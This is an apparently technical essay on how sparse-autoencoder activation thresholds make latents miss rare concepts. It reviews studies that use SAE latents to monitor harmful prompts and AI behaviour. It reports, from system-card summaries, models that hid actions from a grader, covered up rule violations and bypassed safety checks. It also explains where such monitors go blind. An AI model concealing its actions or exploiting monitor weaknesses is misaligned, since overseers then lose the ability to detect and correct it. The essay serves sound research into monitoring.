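| 1 in 100 tokens | 3.20 | 79% | 690 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.76 | 59% | 84 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.33 | 37% | 7.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.90 | 18% | 0.5 |

The signal is equally strong in every row. In the last row, the threshold is well above the concept's average pre-activation, so the latent misses more than four occurrences in five.

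Reconstruction error alone keeps the threshold for the rarest concept high, because false activations outnumber correct ones until the pre-activation is very high. Removing the sparsity penalty (λ = 0) lowers the threshold only from 4.90 to 4.88 and raises recall from 18% to 19%. In this model, training the SAE with a higher L0 would therefore hardly help.

The calculation makes the same simplifying assumptions as the earlier ones, including perpendicular decoder directions, a fixed encoder direction and fully converged thresholds. The false alarm rates also depend on the far tail of the interference, which may not follow a normal distribution. So the exact percentages don't carry over to real SAEs, though the general effect of rarity should.

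### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Suppose that missing the rarest concept costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. The best cut-off is the point where lowering it a little further would add as much cost in false alarms as it saves in misses:

1,000 · p · e^(4θ − 8) = 1 − p

For a concept that appears in 1 in 100,000 tokens, this gives a cut-off of 3.15. The next table compares the two cut-offs on 10 million tokens, 100 of which contain the concept.

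| Cut-off | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.90, from training | 18 | 82 | 5 | 82,000 |
| 3.15, from the costs | 80 | 20 | 8,100 | 28,000 |

The lower cut-off produces about 8 false alarms per 10,000 tokens, and only about one alarm in a hundred is correct. It still reduces the total loss from detection errors by two thirds.

The new cut-off is almost the same as the one training produces for a concept on 1 in 100 tokens, because counting each miss 1,000 times shifts the cut-off in much the same way as making the concept 1,000 times more common. SAE training doesn't weight misses like this, so a missed reference to a recipe and a missed sign of deception add the same amount to the loss if their strengths are the same.

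The best cut-off also depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm blocks a user's request, 8,100 false alarms may be unacceptable, but an even lower cut-off might be better when an alarm only triggers a second check that takes little compute.

### Many tokens, one decision

A monitor usually has to classify a whole prompt or conversation. A common method is max-pooling, which takes a latent's highest activation on any token in the text. A single detection is then enough to flag the text, even if it is a false alarm.

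Let r be the recall on a single token and f the false alarm rate. If m tokens contain the concept, the latent detects it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ. For a harmless text of n tokens, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With texts of 1,000 tokens:

| Cut-off | Detected if 1 token contains the concept | Detected if 10 tokens contain it | Harmless texts flagged |
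|---|---|---|---|
| 4.90 | 18% | 87% | 0.05% |
| 4.00 | 50% | 99.9% | 3% |
| 3.15 | 80% | Over 99.9% | 56% |

Pooling makes the high threshold much less harmful if the concept appears on several tokens. But the low threshold becomes much less useful, because it produces at least one false alarm in more than half of harmless texts. A threshold that works well for single tokens can therefore be far too low for long texts.

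These formulas hold only if tokens are independent, and they are not. If a concept is faint throughout a text, all ten tokens may fall below the threshold, and recall could stay close to 18%. Interference also tends to recur within a text, so fewer than 56% of the texts may have false alarms. Pooling helps most when a concept is strong on at least one token.

### How a threshold lowers AUC

Most of the studies below report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUC covers every possible cut-off for the classifier, but the autoencoder's activation threshold can still affect it.

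But an SAE applies its own threshold before the classifier receives the latent's output. Every example below that threshold scores zero, so no later adjustment can rank them. In the worked model, the raw pre-activation has an AUC of 0.998. A threshold of 3.20 lowers the AUC to 0.89, and a threshold of 4.90 lowers it to 0.59, which is barely better than guessing.

The threshold or a missing latent could lower AUC. To separate the two effects, you could train one classifier on the latents' outputs, a second on the same latents' pre-activations and a third on the full activation vector. Any improvement from the first to the second would come from removing the threshold. If the third still did better than the second, the chosen latents' directions would lack some of the relevant information.

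### Harmful intent

The best-known comparison tested how well SAE latents and a dense linear probe detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, 2025). A dense linear probe is a classifier that gives a weight to every entry of the activation vector. Both methods used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

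The researchers expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar data because they thought a classifier based on a few meaningful latents would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training set. To test this, they trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets. Some harmful test prompts included jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's refusals) that did not appear in the training set. Some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but only asked the model to repeat it in capital letters or find synonyms for its key words.

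The dense probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single latent fit even the training set well. Combinations of roughly 5 to 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector. This reduced performance by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The SAE had therefore removed information that was useful for the task. As with any reconstruction error, the lost information could have come from concepts with no latent or from weak signals below a threshold.

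The researchers listed four possible explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts that the model uses.
- The SAE may represent the relevant concepts poorly.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the SAE.
- The SAE may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal, so that a classifier has no reason to prefer the real one.

They guessed that several of these explanations applied and did not try to separate them. A threshold could contribute to the second, but they did not test the latents' pre-activations. The near-perfect dense probe also suggests that most of these prompts gave a clear signal, so the experiment provides little evidence about faint signals.

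SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in the training data. Among the latents that best separated the two training sets, they noticed one for question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences, which probably improved the dense probe too. Finding such a pattern requires a latent that is active on many examples, so it is much easier than catching every case of a rare concept.

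### What the comparison was testing

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment did not really test how well SAEs divide activations into concepts. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers on unfamiliar data. The experiment also depended on the assumption that a classifier generalises better when it uses only a few concepts, which could be false whatever interpretability method is used.

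One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap implied the SAE had not found the right concepts. The researchers also based their decision to put less effort into SAEs on other evidence, including failed attempts at other practical tasks and the low sensitivity of some latents.

Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of "harmful intent" might differ slightly from the dataset's definition. A latent could then follow the model's concept perfectly and still lose to a probe trained on the dataset's labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse, instead of a human label. This would be a fairer test of whether latents follow the model's own concepts, though the human definition often matters more for a monitor.

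Marks also argued that interpretability is most valuable when nobody has suitable labelled data. For instance, it may be hard to collect examples that distinguish a model giving the answer it believes from one giving the answer it thinks a person believes. You can't train a reliable probe without such examples, so a latent with low recall might still be the best tool available. Without labels, though, it would also be hard to measure the latent's recall.

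### More than a hundred classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a broader study of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, spam or ungrammatical sentences. They used JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they chose the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a classifier on up to 128 of them.

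The researchers tested whether adding SAE classifiers to a set of five standard methods would improve performance. For each task, they picked the method that did best on a validation set and measured its AUC on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAEs did not help on average when training data was scarce or unbalanced. When some of the labels were wrong, an SAE classifier did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

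The test with unbalanced data is limited evidence of how SAEs handle rare concepts, for two reasons. The rarest class made up 5% of the examples, which is 5,000 times as common as a concept on 1 in 100,000 tokens. More importantly, the researchers changed the balance only for the classifiers. The SAE's thresholds came from its own earlier training data, so they were the same whether the class made up 5% or 50% of the examples.

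SAEs with a higher L0 gave better classifiers, while the number of latents hardly mattered. We would expect a higher L0 to help if lower cut-offs let more of the signal through. But SAEs with different L0 values also learn different directions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs, including JumpReLU and BatchTopK, did slightly better than the original ReLU design, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that the jump in the output is not the main problem, because ReLU SAEs, which have no such jump, should otherwise have done better than the newer designs. The position of the cut-off could still matter.

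Replacing each latent's activation with 1 if it was above 1, and with 0 otherwise, made the classifiers worse. The strength of an active latent therefore helped even on tasks with yes-or-no labels.

When a latent misses a concept, the cause can be hard to identify afterwards. A latent that responded to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers tested the phrase "living room" in 15 other languages, the latent was inactive on the French version. The latent might represent only the English phrase, in which case its label is too broad. Another latent might cover the French phrase, or the French signal might fall just below the threshold. The latent's pre-activation on the French phrase would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers reported only its output.

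### Where SAE latents did better

Anthropic researchers got more encouraging results on a narrower task, recognising harmful prompts about biological weapons. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., October 2024) compares classifiers that use latents with classifiers that use raw activations. The researchers tested an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had one million latents.

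With max-pooling, the latents matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on artificial prompts. On prompts written by people, raw activations from the last token did slightly better. The latents' largest advantage was on prompts translated into other languages or encodings, where their AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

The SAE in that test was trained on data that was 90% biology. Including the extra biology data improved the latents' performance on every dataset except the human-written one. The extra data might have given the SAE more latents for biological concepts. In the worked model, however, a concept that becomes more common in the training data also gets a lower threshold. Raising its frequency from 1 in 100,000 tokens to 1 in 100 would raise recall from 18% to 79% without adding a latent. The experiment didn't separate these effects, and its SAEs used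 an L1 penalty instead of a JumpReLU threshold.

Pooling over the whole text, rather than the latents themselves, explains part of the advantage. Pooling gave the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt as the last token alone. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the method on 60 of their own tasks. SAE classifiers beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks when they used only the last token, and on 19.6% with max-pooling. The figure fell to 8.7% when the standard methods also had a good way to combine tokens.

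The Anthropic researchers also looked for harmful-content signals in the SAE's reconstruction error. Where a classifier using latents did worse than one using raw activations, adding the error to its inputs closed the gap. The researchers were surprised that a classifier using only the error did about as well as the others. They suggested that shrinkage had left part of every active feature in the error. If so, the signal was lost because the SAE underestimated how strongly features were active, not because latents failed to activate.

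Classifiers can also fail even when no latent drops to zero. One latent for academic formatting instructions was active mostly on harmless training prompts, so the SAE-based classifier treated it as a sign of harmlessness. When the researchers added formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier rated almost all of them as harmless. The classifier based on raw activations failed in the same way. Changing the SAE's thresholds would not reliably fix this, because the classifier learned the misleading association from its training data.

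*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a successful commercial use of an SAE. Goodfire wanted to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese company Rakuten. For privacy reasons, it had to use artificial messages to train classifiers that would work on real ones. It used a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents for Llama 3.1 8B.

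SAE classifiers had the best recall of all the probes on real messages, and Rakuten deployed them. A small language model trained for the task did equally well on one measure and better on another. Goodfire suggested several reasons its results differed from earlier ones, including a larger shift between training and real data, a smaller SAE, classifying each token instead of each prompt, and Japanese text. Probes on raw activations did better in a test on English alone.

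This is good evidence that an SAE can reach high recall despite its cut-off. But personal details are common in ordinary text and usually explicit, so a name is much easier for a latent to detect than a rare sign of deception.

### Counting latents for safety concepts

A monitor also needs latents for the concepts it is supposed to detect. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how the sparsity setting affects the number of such latents. They trained TopK SAEs with 20,480 latents on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, and looked for latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism.

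To find candidates, they wrote pairs of queries that were as similar as possible, except that only one of them contained the concept. A latent qualified if it was active on enough of the queries with the concept and on few enough of those without it. At layer 17, the SAEs trained on the output of the MLP block gave these results:

| k | Latents active on each token | Reconstruction error | Safety-related latents found |
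|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.035 | 366 |
| 200 | 1% | 0.019 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.013 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 0.006 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 9.8% | 0.0004 | 0 |

Reconstruction kept improving as k grew, but the number of safety-related latents peaked at 200. The SAE with the most accurate reconstruction had none, so reconstruction error is a poor basis for choosing an SAE for safety monitoring.

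Weng and colleagues explain the decline as a shortage of latents. They argue that safety concepts occupy a small part of the model's activation space, and that raising k beyond a certain point spreads the latents more evenly over the whole space, which leaves fewer for safety. The increase from 20 to 200 could instead come from the weaker signals that a larger k lets through.

The decline has another possible explanation. With k = 2,000, each token activates nearly a tenth of all latents, so many latents are probably active somewhere in both queries of a pair. Such a latent would fail the test even if it responded more strongly to the query with the concept. The cut-off would then be too low for on/off detection, although the latent might still be useful. Comparing activation strengths within each pair would show whether the safety latents had disappeared or only become less selective.

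The study describes safety as a low-frequency domain, but the researchers trained their SAEs on queries and responses from the same four areas, so safety concepts must have been much more common in that data than in ordinary text. The results show how the sparsity setting affects safety latents when the SAE has plenty of relevant examples. A general-purpose SAE might find fewer safety latents.

Evidence from medicine supports the idea that general-purpose SAEs lack latents for specialised concepts. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions. These SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20 percentage points more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs. They also cite an earlier finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60%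 of the boroughs.

The borough example is good evidence of missing latents. The comparison on medical text is harder to interpret because specialised training could both add latents and lower thresholds, as with the biology data. Some improvement was also likely anyway, because the medical SAEs were trained on the same kind of text they were tested on.

*Safe-SAIL* also includes a case in which the model itself may be responsible for a weak signal. The researchers gave the model a request involving child exploitation in English and in Hindi. It refused the English version but gave a harmful answer to the Hindi one. They then compared three latents for sexual exploitation and trafficking:

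| Latent | Activation in English | Activation in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.62 | 0 |
| Second | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Weng and colleagues concluded that the model did not properly understand the request in Hindi. The failure to refuse and the partial weakening of two of the latents both fit this explanation. If it is right, those latents accurately reflected a weak representation. The first latent's zero is harder to interpret, because TopK could have removed a weak signal. A monitor that relied on that latent would have missed the request when the model's safeguards had also failed.

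### Setting thresholds after training

A monitor can use an alarm level different from the SAE's own cut-off. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built a filter for harmful prompts, later called ConceptGuard, that sets a separate alarm level for each latent. They trained an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents on 1,500 harmful prompts, using the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They kept 134 latents after discarding those that were almost never active or that mostly responded to words such as "here".

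One way to set the alarm level was to take a latent's average activation and add a fixed number of standard deviations. The filter then combined the alarms according to a simple rule. On 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, the best versions of each rule gave:

| Rule for blocking a prompt | Standard deviations above average | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
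| Any latent raises an alarm | 3.5 | 93% | 91% |
| At least 8 latents raise an alarm | 3 | 83% | 41% |
| At least 8 latents raise an alarm on the same token | 2.5 | 79% | 22% |
| At least 10 alarms in total | 3 | 70% | 24% |

For comparison, Llama Guard 3, a small model made for this purpose, blocked 39% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones.

The first row shows the problem with pooling. With 134 latents and a prompt of 50 tokens, there are 6,700 chances for a false alarm. If these were independent, a false alarm rate of less than 4 in 10,000 for each would block 91% of harmless prompts. Requiring several latents to agree on the same token was much more effective than raising each latent's alarm level.

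Even the best rule would be hard to use when harmful prompts are rare. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and the rule blocks 79% of harmful prompts and 22% of harmless ones, only about 1 in 275 blocked prompts is harmful. Real performance might also be worse than the figures in the table, because the researchers tried many settings and reported the best ones, apparently choosing and scoring them on the same test prompts.

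Poor latents seem a more likely cause of these errors than poor thresholds. Aswal and Hudelot found that each of the 134 latents responded strongly to several categories of harm, and an SAE on the first layer mostly has access to simple properties of the words. The SAE also learned only from harmful prompts, so nothing in its training encouraged latents that distinguish harmful from harmless text.

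The alarm levels in this experiment could only make the latents stricter, because they could not recover cases where the ReLU had already set the output to zero. The experiment therefore shows how a separate cut-off can reduce false alarms, but not whether a lower one would catch harmful cases that the latents missed.

### Latents in system cards and audits

AI companies have also begun to use SAE latents to examine their own models before release. Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview has a long section on the model's internal activity, which covers the monitoring of training transcripts, destructive actions, attempts to cover up wrongdoing, and signs that the model recognised it was being tested without saying so.

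According to *Section 4b* of an online summary of the card, an automated system found latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), then checked samples of training transcripts. Another part, *White-Box Interpretability*, reports that the SAE used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, with latents labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", among others.

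In the published cases, these latents mainly help explain behaviour. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes latents for concealment and manipulation that were active while the model took forbidden actions. In one training episode, the model's internal activity indicated that it was working out how to hide its actions from the system grading it, although this did not appear in its written reasoning.

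An active latent can be valuable evidence in such a case, even if its recall is low. The investigators already know which transcript to examine, and they can read the text to check whether the latent's label fits. Using latents to show that a behaviour did not occur is much harder.

These behaviours are very rare. kenhuangus, a newsletter on AI agents, reports that early versions of Mythos Preview tried to cover up rule violations in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model bypassing safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless completions would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case.

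These rates should not be put directly into the threshold formula, because the threshold depends on how often a *concept* appears in the SAE's training data, while the number of false alarms depends on how often the *behaviour* occurs in use. Concealment is common in novels and news reports, so a latent for it may have a moderate threshold even if the model almost never conceals anything itself, but the latent would also activate on harmless stories about secrets. A latent for a more specific concept, such as the model hiding its own actions from a grader, would produce fewer false alarms, but the concept might be so rare in the training data that its latent had a very high threshold or never formed.

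The higher a latent's recall, the stronger the evidence that a concept is absent when the latent is off. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a token involves concealment, and the latent for concealment is off. The probability falls to 17% if the latent's recall is 80%, as with the lower cut-off in the worked model, but only to 45% if its recall is 18%. To estimate the latent's actual recall, the auditor would need confirmed cases that were found without using it, because cases found through the latent exclude the ones it missed.

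## Can the cut-off be softened, recalibrated or bypassed?

You can move the cut-off without retraining the SAE, because the encoder still computes the values below it. Other methods change how an SAE selects its latents, or replace single directions with groups of directions. Most of these methods still set weak signals to zero at some point, and those that keep weak signals also admit more interference. If you already know which concept to look for, a separate classifier often avoids the problem.

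### Reading the pre-activations

Anyone with an SAE's weights can read a latent's pre-activation instead of its output, without extra computation. In the previous section's model of a concept that appears on 1 in 100,000 tokens, this raises the AUC from 0.59 to 0.998.

That works for a few chosen latents, but reading the whole dictionary this way brings back the interference that the thresholds removed. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, and interference gives each one a normally distributed pre-activation with a standard deviation of 1:

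| Cut-off for every latent | Latents active on each token through interference alone |
|---|---|
| 4.90 | 0.008 |
| 3.15 | 13 |
| 2 | 373 |
| 0 | 8,192 |

At a cut-off of 2, a token with 50 real concepts would have several times as many false ones.

Weak pre-activations may also be inaccurate, because the original JumpReLU recipe, like TopK, updates a latent's encoder only on tokens where the latent is on.

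Recalibrating a single pre-activation cannot fully solve this. In the French and food example, interference alone gave the food latent a pre-activation of 0.56, and so did a weak food concept. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, prove a general version. They assume that features are either on or off and that the activation vector contains random noise. Under these assumptions, if a feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, no function of one fixed projection gives the exact probability that the feature is present. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK SAEs with a fixed threshold.

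However, the proof does not establish how large the error is. A dense linear probe also uses one fixed projection, yet one detected harmful intent almost perfectly in the DeepMind comparison. Training can find a probe direction that avoids the interference relevant to one task, whereas an SAE's encoder direction has to support reconstruction.

### Setting a threshold for each concept

With labelled examples, you can choose a separate detection threshold for each latent. Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) do this in *ActivationReasoning*, a system that detects concepts from SAE latents and applies logical rules to them. For example, it can infer "Golden Gate Bridge" from "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA".

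The system can represent a concept with one latent, a weighted sum of several, or a small decision tree that combines them. It then picks the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive examples above the threshold and the share of negative examples below it.

Helff and colleagues tested this on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers in 14 categories of harm. They used Llama 3.1 8B and an SAE with about 262,000 latents. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

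| Method | All categories | Terrorism | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE latent | 57.9% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| One latent with its own threshold | 73.4% | 52.2% | 51.2% |
| Up to five latents | 79.2% | 72.4% | 51.1% |
| Decision tree | 83.0% | 86.0% | 62.0% |

The overall improvement from the first row to the second may not be due to the threshold alone, because the two methods also chose their latents differently. For terrorism, a separate threshold on one latent did not help, but combining latents did, apparently because the evidence was spread over several of them. For misinformation, even the decision tree did poorly, which suggests that the SAE had no suitable latents.

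In another test, the system had to recognise colours described indirectly, such as "painted like a tomato" instead of "red". Plain SAE latents identified none of these colours, while the system recovered most of them. This is encouraging for weak signals, but the system applies its thresholds after the SAE has kept only its largest outputs and set the rest to zero. It can make a latent stricter or combine weak outputs, but it can't recover the zeroed signals. Recovering those would require applying the new threshold to the pre-activation.

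Balanced accuracy is also a poor target for rare concepts. It gives the same weight to the two rates, however many more negative examples there are. In the previous section's model, where the concept raises the average pre-activation from 0 to 4, the best cut-off by this measure is 2 at any frequency. On 10 million tokens, 100 of which contain the concept, this gives:

| Cut-off | Detected | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 false alarms |
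|---|---|---|---|
| 4.90, from SAE training | 18 | 5 | 82,000 |
| 3.15, from the costs | 80 | 8,100 | 28,000 |
| 2, from balanced accuracy | 98 | 227,500 | 230,000 |

Recalibrating for the wrong target can therefore be worse than keeping the original threshold.

The larger difficulty is finding positive examples. To find 100 occurrences of this concept by random sampling, you would have to label about 10 million tokens. A small sample leaves the recall uncertain. If a latent detects all of 10 known cases, you can be 95% confident only that its recall is above 74%. If it detects all of 100, that lower bound rises to 97%. You could write artificial examples instead, but they may express the concept more clearly than real ones, which would make the chosen threshold too high.

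### Learning how many latents to keep

SoftSAE, designed by Stępień and colleagues, corrects TopK's fixed budget by predicting k for each input. In the earlier example with three French texts, it could keep three latents for the restaurant review that mentions a lawsuit and only one for the weather report.

The prediction comes from a small network:

k̂ = k_max · sigmoid(network(x))

The sigmoid keeps k̂ between 0 and k_max. During most of training, SoftSAE multiplies each latent's output by a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to k̂. For the lawsuit review with k̂ = 2, the weights might be 0.99 for French, 0.70 for law and 0.31 for food. The food latent still affects the reconstruction, so training can adjust both the latent and k̂. A penalty applies when the average k̂ exceeds a target.

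The cut-off is soft for only part of training. Stępień and colleagues found that an SAE could encode information in latents with tiny weights, so they switched to hard TopK for the last 10,000 of about 146,000 training steps. They also use hard TopK after training, so a latent just outside the top k̂ outputs exactly zero.

On Gemma 2 2B, they measured absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one. Lower scores are better:

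| Target k | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.255 | 0.317 | 0.105 | 0.299 |
| 40 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.056 | 0.226 |
| 80 | 0.159 | 0.116 | 0.015 | 0.093 |
| 160 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| 320 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.110 | 0.029 |

SoftSAE had less absorption than TopK in four of the five settings, but Matryoshka SAEs had far less than either, except at k = 320. SoftSAE also explained slightly less variance than TopK and took about 6 hours to train, compared with 2.5 for TopK. None of these tests measured whether SoftSAE detects weak concepts more often.

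The predicted k̂ can be wrong. When the researchers hid parts of complex images, smooth blurring lowered k̂ more than solid black rectangles did, apparently because the network treated the rectangles' sharp edges as content. A latent near the cut-off could therefore turn on or off because of an irrelevant change elsewhere in the input.

### Estimating latents in several steps

An encoder that computes every latent once cannot take account of what the other latents have already explained. A second step can. In the French and food example, you could subtract the active latents' contributions from the activation vector, then project what is left onto the food direction:

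| Text | Food pre-activation | Food projection after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| French at strength 2, no food | 0.56 | 0 |
| Food at strength 0.56, no French | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| French at strength 2, food at 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |

The subtraction separates the first two texts, which the pre-activation could not do. It also recovers most of the food signal in the third text, which fell just under the threshold of 1.

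BeFOND, the method that Vafaii and colleagues introduce, repeats this kind of correction. It has no encoder. It keeps a probability that each latent is on and updates all the probabilities together over several steps. In the simplest case, with noise of variance 1, they settle where:

log-odds of latent i = prior log-odds + φᵢ · r − ½‖φᵢ‖²

The prior log-odds reflect how often the latent is on overall. φᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, and r is the part of the activation vector that the other latents leave unexplained. If the French latent accounts for the evidence for the food latent, r shrinks and the food latent is less likely to be on.

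A rare latent still needs a larger projection here, because of the prior. For a concept on 1 in 100,000 tokens and a φ of length 4, the concept is more likely present than absent only once the projection passes 4.88, which is also the trained threshold without a sparsity penalty. Below that point, however, the output is a small probability instead of zero. Raising an alarm whenever the probability exceeds 0.1% gives a cut-off of 3.15, the best value in the cost example. BeFOND therefore lets the user choose the cut-off, provided that its probabilities are accurate. They are approximations, because the method treats the latents as independent of each other once the input is known.

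BeFOND also changes how rare latents learn. With ordinary gradient training, a feature that is active on 1 in 10,000 tokens gets updates that are on average 100 times smaller than those for a feature active on 1 in 100. BeFOND's learning rule divides out this difference, and Vafaii and colleagues prove that rare and common features then learn at the same rate under idealised conditions. On synthetic data with 16,384 known features, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of them better than every SAE they compared it with.

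BeFOND was also tested on Gemma 2 2B with about 524,000 latents. A classifier that used one latent reached an average accuracy of 78.9% over 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for both a Matryoshka SAE and the Gemma Scope SAE. The differences in accuracy were smaller when the classifier could use five latents. BeFOND used 50 million training tokens, whereas the Gemma Scope SAE used 8 billion.

These results don't show how much the repeated steps contributed, because BeFOND changes both inference and learning. The steps do matter on synthetic data, where removing the interactions between latents made BeFOND worse at recovering overlapping features. But adding them to an existing SAE may not be enough. Vafaii and colleagues cite an experiment in which iterative inference with an SAE's own decoder directions did not close the gap in feature recovery. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026),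 in *Shaped SAEs*, note that choosing latents one at a time has improved reconstruction on language models, but not sparse probing or absorption.

BeFOND takes more computation too, with ten steps per token in the Gemma tests. It assumes that every feature is either on or off. Its graded output is the probability that a feature is present rather than the feature's strength, so the mismatch with concepts that vary continuously remains.

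Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues propose a simpler change. Their SAE still ends in TopK, but it has no separate constant or threshold for each latent, so a latent cannot enter the top k just because training gave it a large constant. It beat the SAEs they compared it with on one set of benchmarks, but the gains on the 113 probing tasks were marginal.

### Keeping negative values

JumpReLU and ReLU discard all negative pre-activations, however large. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the single threshold with one on each side of zero. With both thresholds at 1 and no other scaling, the outputs are:

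| Pre-activation | −2.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Two-sided threshold | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

One latent can now represent both "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", which would otherwise need two latents. The high-frequency latents that came in opposite pairs are natural candidates for this. But the hard cut remains, so it still removes weak signals of either sign.

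Wieciech and colleagues compared their design with Gated SAEs twice as wide, at three positions in each of two small language models. With 64 active latents per token, the reconstructions were about equally good, and the share of latents that never activated was 35 to 82 percentage points lower in their design.

Capacity improved more clearly than interpretability. In a blinded check, a judge could rarely identify opposite meanings for the positive and negative sides of a latent. One latent responded to a group called Parent Revolution on one side and to Rupert Murdoch's media companies on the other. A monitor would need a separate label and threshold for each sign. The researchers did not run probing benchmarks, so it is unclear whether keeping negative values improves detection.

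### Replacing directions with groups

A block-sparse featurizer replaces each latent with a small group of directions, called a block. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduces three versions. Each block outputs a vector with a few coordinates. The vector's norm measures how strongly the concept is present, and the coordinates show where in the concept's range the input lies.

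This suits the earlier example of a time of day on a circle of radius 1. A block with two perpendicular directions gives a time at angle φ the coordinates (cos φ, sin φ), whose norm is always 1. With a cut-off of 0.95, the block is on at every time of day and its coordinates give the exact time, whereas ordinary latents with that threshold had to divide the circle into ten pieces. But the cut-off still removes weak instances of the concept. If the concept's strength falls to 0.9, the block turns off completely.

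Two of the three versions keep the k blocks with the largest norms and set the rest to zero. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which applies the method to robot-control models, also sets unselected blocks to exactly zero. The third version applies soft thresholding to each block's norm. This removes the jump at the cut-off, but it brings back shrinkage and still sets small norms to zero.

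On artificial data made of lines, circles and other known shapes, one block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of its matching shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues then studied InceptionV1, an image model in which several neurons each detect curves at particular angles. Each SAE latent also covered only some of the angles, but a single block covered all 360 degrees.

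An independent test in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) gave less favourable results. It used artificial data built from 128 shapes, with four present at a time. Blocks recovered 77% of the variance on average, compared with 36% for single SAE latents and up to 65% for latents grouped after training. Some shapes still split across two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes.

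Changing the selection rule to reduce splitting raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. Under the new rule, a block cannot join the active set if it overlaps too much with a stronger block already there. However, a block can then turn off because of another block, as latents do under TopK. With ordinary blocks, most features in the image models DINOv3 and CLIP were split among several blocks.

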